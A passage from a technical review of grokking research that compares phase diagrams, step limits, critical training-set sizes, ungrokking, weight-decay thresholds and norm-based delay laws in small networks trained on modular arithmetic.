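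where C is nearly constant as long as weight decay is weak. The step limit is part of the formula, so doubling T should halve the learning rate at the border. At weak decay the measured border does follow η ∝ 1/λ approximately, at a product ηλT of about 2.6. In a second map, of 1,890 one-block transformers trained for 60,000 steps on the same pairs, the border lies at about 1.0. Pracher and colleagues varied neither the step limit nor the training set within a map, and they fitted C to the observed border, so the experiment supports the shape of the border more than its predicted dependence on T. They also point out that linear models without feature learning obey the same 1/(ηλ) law. At stronger decay the theory adds a cut-off beyond which extra steps no longer help.

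In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian and colleagues mapped training outcomes over learning rate and weight decay for the operation x^y, with moduli from 97 to 1997. They always trained on half of the table, so the number of training pairs rose from about 4,700 to about two million while the training fraction stayed the same. As the modulus grew, the memorization region shrank and eventually vanished, while the comprehension region appeared and spread. Grokking occurred mainly at intermediate moduli. In another series, they fixed the modulus at 1997 and enlarged only the range of x and y. Memorization again vanished, but grokking never appeared. When they lowered the fixed modulus to 997, grokking reappeared at intermediate ranges.

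Tian and colleagues explain the trend geometrically. Each additional example rules out some settings of the weights, so fewer settings remain that fit the training half but fail on the other half. Capacity may be a simpler explanation. Their transformer has about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode its symbols, and it probably cannot store two million unrelated answers. The training schedule also changed along the series. Their formula gives 150,000 updates at modulus 97 but only about 62,000 at 1997, so the shorter training may explain part of the confusion at large moduli.

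The same article shows that training sets of equal size can lead to different outcomes even when the task and all other settings stay the same. For addition modulo 97 without weight decay, training on a random half of the table led to grokking. When Tian and colleagues kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of a 50% split, test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. Such a training set covers only half of the unordered pairs, while a random one of equal size covers about 75%. With random splits, grokking appeared between training fractions of 40% and 45% (3,764 and 4,234 examples), which cover 64% and 70% of the unordered pairs. When they held the fraction at 50% and gradually put (a, b) and (b, a) on opposite sides more often, grokking appeared between 65% and 68% coverage. Coverage thus predicts the threshold much better than the number of examples does, at least for this symmetric task.

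### How the cut-offs move the borders

The maps use different criteria, so the same word can mean different things on two of them.

| Source | Accuracy required | Step limit | Prompt or delayed generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | above 90% at any point | 100,000 | prompt if the delay is under 1,000 steps |
| Pracher and colleagues | above 90% at the end | 24,000 (MLP), 60,000 (transformer) | no distinction: both count as grokking |
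| Tian and colleagues | at least 95% at the end | about 62,000 to 150,000 | prompt if test accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95% |

Pracher and colleagues, for example, label their run that peaked at 94.8% as forgetting. Under Tian and colleagues' criteria it would be confusion, because its final training accuracy is too low. Under Liu and colleagues' criteria it would count as having fitted its training set, and so at least as memorization.

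The boundary between comprehension and grokking depends just as much on the definitions used. Suppose test accuracy is 55% when the network has fitted its training set, and passes the required level 50,000 steps later. Tian and colleagues would call this comprehension, while Liu and colleagues would call it grokking. If test accuracy is instead 40% at that point and passes the required level 200 steps later, Tian and colleagues would call it grokking, and Liu and colleagues comprehension. Liu and colleagues lowered the required test accuracy to 60% for their phase diagram of MNIST.

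Step limits move the border of memorization just as they move an observed threshold. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) describes a limit that depends on the training fraction. Once one configuration has reached 100% test accuracy at a given fraction, other configurations at that fraction get only 1,000 more steps than it needed. This saves computing time, but it means that slow configurations count as failures.

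### A composite map

The phase diagram most relevant to critical size would plot training fraction against weight decay. No single experiment above provides this diagram for clean labels over a wide range, but separate experiments on transformers trained on modular addition provide some points.

| Weight decay | Modulus | Training fraction (pairs) | Measured outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
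| 0 | 97 | 40% (3,764) | no full generalization in 150,000 steps | Tian and colleagues |
| 0 | 97 | 45% (4,234) | grokking | Tian and colleagues |
| 0.1 | 97 | 20% (1,882) | grokking, mean delay about 203,000 steps | Manir and Rupa |
| 0.1 | 197 | 20% (7,762) | grokking at 35,000–45,000 steps | Tang and colleagues |
| 1 | 113 | 20% (2,554) | memorization at 40,000 steps | Nanda and colleagues |
| 1 | 113 | 30% (3,831) | grokking | Nanda and colleagues |
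| 1 | 113 | 60% (7,661) | comprehension | Nanda and colleagues |

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the table modulo 97 (1,882 pairs) with a weight decay of 1 generalized after an average of 14,260 steps over five seeds. Nanda and colleagues used the same fraction and weight decay, with more pairs, and still saw no generalization at 40,000 steps. The step limit cannot explain this disagreement, so the modulus or some detail of the set-up must also matter.

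The measured points suggest memorization at small training fractions and low weight decay, comprehension at large fractions, and grokking in between. Very high weight decay should produce confusion, as it did in Manir and Rupa's wide MLP. The threshold from that MLP does not apply to the transformers, because the effect of a given weight decay depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the loss.

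The slope of the border between memorization and grokking is inferred. Kataria's fit implies that halving the training fraction would require about nine times the weight decay for a network to generalize within the same number of steps. If the time to generalize is instead inversely proportional to weight decay, as in *Omnigrok*, the factor is about four. Both figures assume that the effects of data and weight decay multiply, although Kataria found that weight decay helps less when there is more data.

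Another inference is that the border becomes vertical at some minimum training fraction, below which no amount of weight decay or training would help. The toy map in *Omnigrok* suggests this, but the transformer experiments do not test it. None of these experiments shows how the border of the confusion phase moves with the training fraction.

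## Retraining on less data and the competition between circuits

Every run in a sweep starts from random weights, so a failure to generalize can mean that the training set is too small or that training was too short. Varma and colleagues tested a theory of why small training sets favour memorization by taking networks that already generalized and training them further with most of the examples removed. These networks had already found the rule, so the experiment shows whether training on fewer examples preserves it.

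### Efficiency and the crossover size

In this theory, a circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. If two circuits both give the right answers on the training data, weight decay favours the more efficient one, and the network can lower its total loss by shifting weight norm towards it.

Suppose a network fits D examples and one more is added. The best network for the larger set can't be more efficient than the best network for the smaller set, since it also fits the smaller set. A generalizing circuit already answers the new example correctly, so it can stay as it is. A memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and needs extra norm to fit it, which lowers its efficiency.

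Let P_gen and P_mem(D) be the norms that the two circuits need to produce logits of the same size. P_gen is constant and P_mem(D) rises with D. Varma and colleagues assume that memorizing is cheaper for a very small set of, say, fewer than five examples. The crossover size is then the solution of

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

A solution need not exist, since a small table may run out of entries before memorizing becomes the more expensive option.

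To work out what happens near the crossover, Varma and colleagues analysed a model in which each circuit has an adjustable strength, w_gen or w_mem, and the network adds up their logits. The loss is

cross-entropy(w_gen + w_mem) + (α/2) · [(w_gen^(1/κ) · P_gen)² + (w_mem^(1/κ) · P_mem)²]

where κ sets how quickly logits grow with the weights. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. Both circuits give the same training answers, so the cross-entropy depends only on their combined strength, and the penalty alone determines the split. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit gets everything. If κ is below 2, both keep a share:

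w_gen / w_mem = (P_mem / P_gen)^(2κ/(2−κ))

In a simulation with κ = 1.2, the exponent is 3, so a circuit that needs half the norm ends up eight times as strong.

The strength of weight decay, α, cancels out of this ratio because it multiplies both penalties equally. Weight decay should therefore affect how fast the network moves between the circuits, but not the training-set size at which the preference changes. This assumes that both circuits convert norm into logits by the same law. Otherwise the crossover would depend on the size of the logits, which weight decay affects. In an online discussion of their article, Varma and colleagues wrote that their measurements seemed to contradict the power law in the model, so the crossover's independence from weight decay needs to be tested experimentally.

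The delay in grokking requires the generalizing circuit to develop more slowly than the memorizing circuit, as well as to be more efficient. In the simulation, each circuit's strength was the product of two factors, and one factor of the generalizing circuit started close to zero. Since each factor grows in proportion to the other, the circuit strengthened slowly at first and then quickly, and the test loss fell late. The delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed, and the test loss never fell when the generalizing circuit was the less efficient one.

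### Measuring the two circuits

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, a table of 12,769 pairs. They measured memorization alone by replacing the training answers with random ones, which follow no rule. To measure generalization alone, they trained on large parts of the table and kept the networks in which the waves of the Fourier solution accounted for more than 95% of the logits. They varied the training-set size, weight decay and random seed, sorted the networks into six groups by logit size, and compared weight norms within each group.

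As predicted, memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when they had more examples to store, while generalizing networks needed the same norm at every training-set size. The norm also varied much more among memorizing networks, and the best of them produced the same logits with a smaller norm than the generalizing networks.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on random answers may memorize differently from one trained on real sums. One known difference is that a network trained on real sums can store a single answer for both a + b and b + a, which random answers do not allow. This probably matters little near the crossover, because when 12% of the table is in the training set, only about one training pair in eight also has its mirror image there.

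### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues first trained networks on the whole table, then continued training them on a random subset, with the removed pairs as the test set. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this loss of previously learned answers ungrokking.

One set of runs covered seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the table), with ten seeds each. Networks retrained on the smallest subsets had poor test accuracy, and some of those retrained on about 800 to 1,000 pairs (6% to 8%) ended at around 70%. When Varma and colleagues plotted final test accuracy against subset size for several strengths of weight decay, the curves almost coincided. This is compatible with Power and colleagues' finding that weight decay more than halves the data needed, because that finding concerns generalization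 from scratch within a step limit. Nine other tasks, from modular arithmetic and permutation groups, gave similar results after 100,000 steps of retraining, although the independence from weight decay held for most but not all of them.

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is a special case, but the theory makes more specific predictions about it: removing examples is enough to cause it, accuracy falls sharply around a particular training-set size, and weight decay does not change that size.

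The result also counts against some rival explanations of grokking. If networks generalize late only because a good internal representation is hard to find, a network that already has one should keep it. If small training sets fail only because they contain too little data to determine the rule, a network that has already learned the rule should also keep it, since it still fits every remaining example. Another theory holds that training moves randomly among solutions until it reaches the general one. Training could then leave that solution even if the data stayed the same, but Varma and colleagues never saw this, although they often trained for much longer than grokking had taken.

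They describe the fall in accuracy as a phase transition, but their evidence is a steep curve at a single modulus. In the retrained networks, the ratio between the two circuits' logits shifted steadily over six orders of magnitude as the subset grew, and at a given weight norm even test accuracy changed smoothly.

### Semi-grokking

When κ is below 2, the theory predicts a mixture of both circuits near the crossover, which should give intermediate test accuracy. When κ is larger, the network should use only one circuit. The theory does not determine which case applies to a real network, so Varma and colleagues looked for mixtures by training 200 networks from scratch. They used 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples (12% to 16% of the table), with ten seeds at each size. They chose a range slightly above their estimate of the crossover because networks trained from scratch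 take too long to generalize at smaller sizes.

At least six of the 200 runs ended with clearly middling test accuracy, 83% in one example, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, sometimes on several successive plateaus, before generalizing fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that accuracy steps up each time the network switches to a more efficient generalizing circuit that took longer to learn. They expect that many of the middling runs would have generalized fully with more training. Because an unfinished run would look the same as a stable mixture of circuits, semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is.

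These runs also show how much the step limit affects an observed threshold. One network with 1,532 examples (12% of the table) reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% while its weight norm suddenly dropped. The same kind of network had failed with 2,554 examples (20%) when Nanda and colleagues stopped training after 40,000 epochs.

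With 30% of the table (3,831 pairs) and the same weight decay, their networks typically needed 5,000 to 10,000 epochs. Training time thus grew 1,800- to 3,600-fold between 30% and 12%, or by 52–58% for each 1% of the table removed, which is close to the 40–50% that Power and colleagues measured on S5. Under Kataria's power law, it would have grown only about 6.5-fold. The comparison depends on a single hand-picked run, but it is hard to attribute such a large difference to the choice of run.

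Huang and colleagues looked for semi-grokking on the same task with 11 seeds per setting. For a network with a hidden size of 64, they report it between 2,000 and 3,000 examples (16% to 23%). Their main evidence is accuracy averaged over the seeds, which can be intermediate even if each network either generalizes fully or fails. They also show one run of a smaller network as an example. They use "ungrokking" for networks that memorize from the start and never generalize, so their ungrokking result does not replicate the retraining experiment.

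*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports a similar dependence on training-set size in a different arithmetic task, with numbers written in base 6 or base 8. All runs fitted their training sets within 1,500 steps. With too few integers, test accuracy rose over tens of thousands of steps or stayed below 90%. The boundary was near 500 integers in base 6 and between 4,000 and 8,000 in base 8. This observed threshold is consistent with a crossover but does not show that efficiency causes it.

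### Variation between seeds

Seeds affect the efficiency of both circuits, so each run has its own crossover size. The Fourier solution is a family of circuits that use different waves. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma said that the number and relative strength of the waves might help explain why some circuits are more efficient than others. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why training does not just find the most efficient one. Varma replied that the plateaus in semi-grokking suggest that it often does not, since networks seem to switch between circuits of quite different efficiency.

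The crossover size also depends on the network's initial weights. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that already generalized ended with the same accuracy after retraining on 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single D_crit is an oversimplification, because the initial weights and the course of training influence which circuits the network learns.

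### Grokking without weight decay

In the theory, training favors efficient circuits because of weight decay, but some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect, which adds to that of weight decay. This would explain why networks can still grok without weight decay, but more slowly.

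Generalization is at least harder without weight decay in small arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five networks trained on addition modulo 31 without weight decay generalized within 15,000 epochs, while every run with weight decay that fitted its training set did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* trained networks on 80 of the 100 pairs in addition modulo 10, and 20% of runs generalized without weight decay, compared with 90% at a weight decay strength of 0.1.

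Some networks generalize while their weight norm rises, which more directly challenges theories based on weight norm. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, report many such cases without weight decay. They also show that penalties favouring other properties, such as having few nonzero weights, can induce grokking. *When Data Falls Short* also reports generalization with a rising norm and no weight decay, and argues that this refutes the weight-norm theories. However, its networks learned from the outputs of another network that had already generalized. With neither this help nor weight decay, they did not generalize within 15,000 iterations when trained on 30% of the table modulo 107 (about 3,435 pairs).

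A rising norm does not by itself refute the theory, which compares circuits at equal logits. Without weight decay, nothing stops the logits from growing, so the total norm can increase even as the network moves to a more efficient circuit. But the results of Notsawo and colleagues do show that weight norm cannot be the only factor in the competition between circuits. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) goes further and attributes the benefit of weight decay mainly to preventing rounding errors and needless growth of the logits. This might explain why grokking stalls without weight decay, but it does not obviously explain why a network that already generalizes should lose the rule when examples are removed and weight decay stays on.

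Varma said on the AXRP podcast that the theory should extend to pressures other than weight decay. If a network groks without weight decay, retraining it on subsets of different sizes should again reveal a critical size. He had not run this test. The test would need a control group retrained on the original data, because *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks without weight decay can lose their generalization after about ten million steps even when the training set stays the same.

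### Which solution is stable, and which one training reaches

The crossover size determines which circuit has the lower loss, but training may not reach that circuit. Varma said in the interview that the theory describes where training settles, not how it gets there, and that it does not predict the crossover size. Why generalizing circuits develop more slowly also remains unexplained.

Varma and colleagues showed that the solution a network reaches depends on its starting weights. They trained networks on the same small subsets, starting some from random weights and others from the weights of a network that already generalized. The second group always ended with a lower training loss. The networks trained from scratch had therefore missed a better solution, so their failure to generalize does not show which solution has the lowest training loss.

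The theory therefore explains failures below the crossover better than failures above it. Nanda and colleagues' networks trained on 2,554 examples were probably above it, since the same kind of network later generalized with 1,532, and more training might well have been enough. With 390 examples, even a network that starts with the rule loses it. Missing numbers are probably not the cause, since each number still appears in about seven training pairs on average. The sweeps could not establish that, with weight decay, there is a training-set size below which more training does not lead to lasting generalization, and ungrokking gives the best evidence that there is one.

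At a fixed training-set size, other settings can determine whether a network generalizes or memorizes. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained networks on 3,225 examples of addition modulo 127, 20% of the full table. The networks found the Fourier solution with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized with 0.005. Tian argues that the training data determine which solutions are locally stable. In this account, both generalizing and memorizing solutions are stable near the critical size, and the learning rate can determine which one the network reaches.

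If both solutions are stable over a range of training-set sizes, a network should keep whichever one it already has. Physicists call this hysteresis, and it would explain why retrained networks kept the rule with fewer examples than networks needed to find it. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that networks remain stuck in the worse state until the randomness of training on small batches carries them over a barrier. Varma and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removes this randomness, but their networks still generalized eventually, so networks must also be able to escape without it.

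Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate the two questions explicitly. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, ranks regions of low loss by approximately

n·L + λ·log n

where n is the number of examples, L the training loss and λ a measure of complexity. The region with the lowest value is preferred, and the preference can switch sharply at a critical n. The formula does not determine when training moves from one region to another. Cullen and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 seeds and found that their estimate of λ rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved, which suggests a move to a simpler solution.

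Their formulas alone do not establish that order. For 1,024 hidden units, they give a λ of at most 27,136 for memorization and a reference value of 80,896 for generalization, but the two are not directly comparable because the first is calculated as if the hidden layer were frozen. The measured fall in λ is the better evidence, but it was measured during training on a fixed dataset, so it does not test for a critical number of examples.

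## Regularization and other interventions

Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples networks needed on S5 within a step limit, compared with most other training variants. Varma and colleagues measured where retrained networks settle, and found that the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the training-set size at which they lost the rule. Both findings can be true because the experiments measured different things.

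### How both findings can hold

Power and colleagues' networks started from random weights and had 100,000 steps. Write T(D, λ) for the number of steps that such a network needs to generalize from D examples with weight decay λ. The observed threshold is then the smallest D for which

T(D, λ) ≤ step limit

Stronger weight decay shortens T as long as the network can still fit its training set. Networks with smaller training sets can then generalize before training ends, which lowers the observed threshold. *Omnigrok* found that T is inversely proportional to the weight decay λ. If that holds here, ten times the weight decay lowers the threshold as much as ten times the steps would, by about 800 to 1,000 pairs at the S5 rate.

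The crossover size does not depend on time, and in the theory λ cancels out of it. Stronger weight decay can therefore lower the observed threshold towards the crossover size but should not change the crossover size itself.

Power and colleagues mainly compared training with and without weight decay, whereas the theory covers only changes in the strength of weight decay that is already present. The halving on S5 therefore does not test the theory's prediction.

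A direct test would be to train networks from random weights on subsets of one table, at weight decays such as 0.1, 0.3 and 1, raising the step limit in stages from 10⁵ to 10⁷, and to retrain networks that have already learned the rule on the same subsets. If weight decay changes only the speed, the thresholds from random weights should differ at first and converge when weaker weight decay gets proportionally more steps. None should fall below the size at which retrained networks stop generalizing, and that size should be the same at every weight decay. If the thresholds stayed apart however long training lasted, that would mean weight decay also affects which solution training can reach. Even 10⁷ steps would not bring the thresholds down to the crossover, since Varma and colleagues' run with 1,532 examples took about 18 million steps.

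### An estimated critical weight decay

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, kept the training set fixed and looked for the weakest weight decay that still leads to generalization. The networks were four-layer transformers with 820,000 weights, trained on half of the table for addition modulo 97 (about 4,700 pairs). Verma tried 13 strengths with 10 to 30 seeds each, 210 runs in all, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of runs that generalized. The estimated boundary is a weight decay of 0.0158, with a 95% interval of 0.0109 to 0.0200. Between 0.1 and 2.0, roughly 90% or more of the runs generalized, and the time they needed fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as weight decay increased. At 10, the networks collapsed, and all their attention heads, the units that combine the input symbols, behaved identically.

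The figure of 0.0158 is not an absolute minimum, because Tian and colleagues' networks generalized from half of the same table with no weight decay at all. Verma's own calculation ties the boundary to the length of training. Suppose that generalizing requires weight decay to bring the weight norm 99% of the way to its final level within T steps. The weakest sufficient weight decay is then

λ_c = ln(100) / (η · κ · T)

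where η is the learning rate and κ a correction for the optimizer, fitted to a training run. With η = 0.001, κ = 18.6 and T = 20,000, this gives 0.0124, which is inside the measured interval. On this reading the critical weight decay is another observed threshold, and doubling the training time would halve it.

The agreement only weakly supports the formula. Requiring 50% of the way instead of 99% would give 0.0019, and κ ranged from 8 to 19 across five seeds. Much of κ may also come from the choice of units, because Verma appears to count T in epochs, and each epoch contained nine or ten updates, each of which shrinks the weights. Another 280 runs, on four operations and two network sizes, lasted 10,000 epochs, half the length assumed in the calculation. By the formula, they should have needed about twice the weight decay, but the estimate for the small transformer was 0.0077. Verma attributes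 the difference to the mix of tasks and the weight decay strengths tested.

Verma also fits the time to generalize with (λ − 0.0158)^−0.757, which becomes infinite at the boundary. This contradicts the formula, which gives a finite time at every positive weight decay. The reported times are not enough to determine which is right, because an ordinary power law with an exponent of −0.86 and no critical value gives the same 13-fold drop between weight decays of 0.1 and 2.0.

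### Why the values do not carry over

On the same task, Verma's method gave 0.0511 for a four-layer MLP, 0.0365 for an LSTM and 0.0144 for Mamba; the last two process their input in sequence. The learning rate η also matters, because one step of weight decay with coefficient λ usually removes a fraction ηλ of each weight.

Optimizers also differ in how they combine weight decay with the gradient, the direction in which the training loss changes fastest. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so strong weight decay can outweigh the gradient from the start. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, which keeps the weights moving even when gradients are small. AdamW, which Verma used, applies weight decay separately from this rescaling. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses Adam and adds the decay to the gradient before the rescaling. The decay is therefore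 rescaled too, and the same λ gives a different strength of decay than in AdamW.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) compared two optimizers at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. With AdamW, all five transformers generalized, after about 1,760 steps on average. With plain gradient descent, the weights shrank almost to zero and none of the five fitted its training set.

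| Source | Network and optimizer | η | Outcome by weight decay λ | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | four-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.001 | boundary at 0.0158 | 0.000016 |
| Truong and colleagues (norm separation) | one-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.001 | all ten seeds generalize at each strength from 0.1 to 1 | 0.0001–0.001 |
| Manir and Rupa | transformer, AdamW | 0.001 | fastest at 5 | 0.005 |
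| Manir and Rupa | MLP, gradient descent | 0.03 | fastest at 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| Pracher and colleagues | small MLP, gradient descent | 2.36 | one run generalizes at 0.00012 | 0.00028 |

Manir and Rupa's best values for their two networks differ 5,000-fold in λ but only about 170-fold in ηλ, so the learning rate accounts for part of the gap. The run by Pracher and colleagues also used a different loss function, squared error. A weight decay of 1 is the usual setting for transformers trained with AdamW, but it can be far too strong in other setups. None of ten seeds generalized with it in the 12,000-parameter network of *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*.

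### The norm-separation law

If weight decay sets the speed, it should be possible to calculate the delay from how fast the weights shrink. The norm-separation law does this. Let V_mem be the squared weight norm when the network first fits its training set, and V_post the squared norm after it generalizes. If V shrinks by a constant fraction γ per step, then

delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post)

Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs, most of them on half the addition table modulo 97 (about 4,700 pairs). In ten runs with a weight decay of 1, V fell from about 3,700 to about 300 at a rate of 0.0014 per step. The law predicted a mean delay of 1,251 steps, and the measured mean was 1,000. Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, the correlation between predicted and measured delays was 0.91.

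The study reports that AdamW shrinks V 41% faster than the nominal rate ηλ = 0.001. The comparison should use 2ηλ = 0.002, the rate expected from weight decay alone, because a step that multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ multiplies their squared norm by about 1 − 2ηλ. The measured shrinkage is slower than that, presumably because the gradient pushes the weights back up.

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the mean time to generalize sixfold, from 12,700 steps to 2,100. The learning rate had a larger effect than the law predicts. Reducing it 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, lengthened the time about 120-fold. One of the five runs at the lowest rate did not finish.

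At weight decays of 0.01 and 0.001, no network generalized within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a gap between the two norms, but the runs were probably too short. At 0.01 the delay should be roughly ten times as long as at 0.1, or about 100,000 steps. V had fallen by only 19% when training stopped, as the fitted rate predicts for 15,000 steps at that weight decay. The networks had barely started to shrink, so the final value of V is weak evidence about the norm of the generalizing solution. The failures at high weight decay have a different cause. At a weight decay of 2, only three of ten seeds generalized, after more than 40,000 steps on average, and at 5 none did, because the decay was too strong for the networks even to memorize the training data.

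The main formula depends on training-set size only through the two norms. Memorizing fewer examples takes less norm, so V_mem should fall, if anything, and the delay should shorten. But in Varma and colleagues' runs modulo 113, the time to generalize was at least 1,800 times as long with 12% of the table (1,532 pairs) as with 30% (3,831 pairs), at the same weight decay. To account for this, the logarithm in the law, usually around 2 or 3, would have to reach several thousand. With few examples, most of the delay must therefore come from something other than shrinking weights, probably the slow growth of the generalizing circuit. The full law has a second term for the time after the norm has fallen, but Truong and colleagues treat it as minor.

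The law also cannot account for a critical training-set size, because its proof assumes that the gradient of the training loss is exactly zero once the network fits its training set, so that weight decay always pulls the network away from memorization. With cross-entropy, the gradient never quite reaches zero and can balance the weight decay. Training can therefore settle on memorization, as ungrokking shows.

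### Holding the norm fixed

In a second 2026 study, by partly the same group, Truong and colleagues controlled the weight norm directly, using the modulo-59 experiments that showed how a step limit can mislead. Without intervention, their two-layer MLPs generalized when the weight norm had fallen to about 54.6. The group then repeated the runs from the same starting weights. Once a network had memorized its training set, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of 54.6.

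| ρ | Weight norm | Median steps to generalize (16 seeds, η = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

In a finer sweep, the time grew as about e^(7.6ρ) up to ρ = 1.25, so each additional 10% of norm roughly doubled it. Beyond that, the growth slowed. A similar coefficient, 7.5, fit the results for four moduli from 41 to 71. An eightfold higher learning rate shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Rescaling the weights once and leaving them unconstrained afterward had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back to its usual path.

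The exponential law describes how long generalization takes when the norm cannot fall, so it is compatible with the logarithm in the norm-separation law, which describes how long weight decay takes to lower the norm. In Varma and colleagues' theory, networks can generalize at a fixed norm because a more efficient circuit produces larger logits, and so a lower loss, from the same norm.

The result depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention model without normalization layers, the exponent was about 15. Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network, so shrinking the weights before them hardly changes the output. In a model with such layers, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect on the timing. For such a model, "weight norm" has to refer to the weights after the last normalization layer, because those weights set the size of the logits.

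Holding the norm high may have much the same effect as weakening the weight decay. Truong and colleagues argue that no setting of weight decay can reproduce the slow, high-norm runs, but the comparison behind their argument covered only weight decays of 1 and above. In their own measurements, freely trained networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, the same as the held norm at ρ = 1.15.

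In the free runs, networks generalized at a norm of 56.4 when trained on 30% of the table (1,044 pairs) and 55.7 when trained on 65% (2,263 pairs). This agrees with Varma and colleagues' finding that the generalizing circuit needs the same norm at every training-set size. Networks with less data therefore have to reach about the same norm, and any extra delay must occur before they reach it.

Holding the norm high only delayed generalization, but a low norm may prevent it. In arithmetic modulo 31, networks held 15% below their usual norm memorized their training set but did not generalize within the training limit.

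The group held the norm fixed at only one training fraction, 40% (1,392 pairs). Repeating the experiment with 15%, 20% and 30% of the table would separate the two sources of delay. If small training sets were still just as slow at equal norm, the shortage of examples would be slowing how fast the circuit forms, and stronger weight decay could remove only part of the delay.

### Help from a network trained on another modulus

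*When Data Falls Short* tested a different kind of intervention on one-layer transformers learning addition and subtraction modulo 107, where each table has 11,449 entries. Without it, the transformers generalized from 30% of the table (3,435 pairs) but not from 25% (2,862) or less. These runs were too short to establish the paper's claim that generalization below 25% is impossible, as Varma and colleagues' success with 12% of a slightly larger table shows. Most runs lasted 15,000 iterations, and those at 20% (2,290 pairs) lasted 30,000.

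In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a trained "teacher" as well as the right answers. Here, the teacher had learned the same operation modulo 113 from 35% of its table (4,469 pairs). With distillation, students generalized from 25% and even 20% of their own table, with or without weight decay.

Starting from the teacher's weights also helped. A network that had already learned one modulus quickly learned the other, but without distillation it lost accuracy on the first. With distillation it stayed accurate on the first and performed well on the second with as little as 10% of the second modulus's table (1,145 pairs).

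These results lower the observed threshold if one counts only the student's own examples, but that count leaves out much of the relevant data because the two tables overlap. Whenever a + b is below 107, the sum doesn't wrap around in either modulus, so both tables have the same entry. This covers 5,778 entries, just over half of the student's table, and an equal number agree for subtraction. If both training sets are independent random samples, the teacher saw about 2,000 of these shared entries, most of them missing from the student's training set. The teacher and a student trained on 20% of its own table have together seen about 34% of the student's table, more than the 30% from which networks generalized unaided. For a student trained on 10%, the combined figure is about 26%.

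Extra data cannot fully explain the effect, however. A larger network trained directly on both tables had the same kind of combined data but failed when either table was below the threshold. The teacher provides a finished solution, including an arrangement of the numbers that a new network would have to learn from its examples. Distillation therefore supplies information through the teacher and saves the time needed to extract it.

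Distillation may change the crossover size while the teacher is present. A memorizing student has to store a set of probabilities for each training pair instead of a single answer, which should make memorizing less efficient. Nobody has measured this effect.

An experiment could remove the teacher once the student generalizes, then continue training with weight decay on the student's examples alone. This would test whether the small training set is enough for the student to keep the rule. At 20% it probably is, since 2,290 pairs is far above the 800 to 1,000 at which Varma and colleagues' retrained networks began to lose accuracy on a table of similar size. If so, the teacher only helped the student reach a solution that was already stable. The outcome is harder to predict with 1,145 pairs, which is much closer to that range.

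## Experiments on model size

A larger network could raise or lower the critical training-set size. It has more room to store examples, which should make memorizing easier, but it may also find the general rule sooner. Song and Ye measured both effects for division modulo p, with half of the table in the training set in most runs. They used two-layer transformers and varied the width d, the number of values that represent each symbol. Such a network has 32d² + (2p + 9)d parameters (adjustable weights), so doubling the width nearly quadruples its size.

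### Capacity in bits per parameter

Song and Ye measured how much a network can store by training it on random labels, which it can only memorize, and adding up

log₂V + log₂q

over all training examples. V = p + 2 is the number of possible labels and q is the probability that the network gives to the right one. A network that guesses evenly scores zero bits per example. One that is certain and right scores log₂V, about 6.85 bits when p = 113.

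Song and Ye trained networks of six widths, from 10 to 22, on random datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 examples and recorded the most information that a network of each width stored. This maximum rose by about 0.785 bits per additional parameter. The figure depends on their training method as well as the architecture, since they used dropout and a weight decay of 1, both of which probably hinder memorization.

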